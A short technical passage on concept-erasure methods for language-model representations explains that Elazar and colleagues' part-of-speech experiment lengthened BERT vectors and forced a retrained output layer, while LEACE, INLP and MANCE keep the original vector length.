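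Even a small change in vector length causes this problem. When Elazar and colleagues attached the true part of speech, each vector grew by 32 numbers and no longer fitted BERT's output matrix. They had to extend the matrix with new random weights and train it, so the recovered accuracy came partly from a newly trained layer. LEACE, INLP and MANCE return vectors of the original length, so researchers can put them straight back into the unchanged model.
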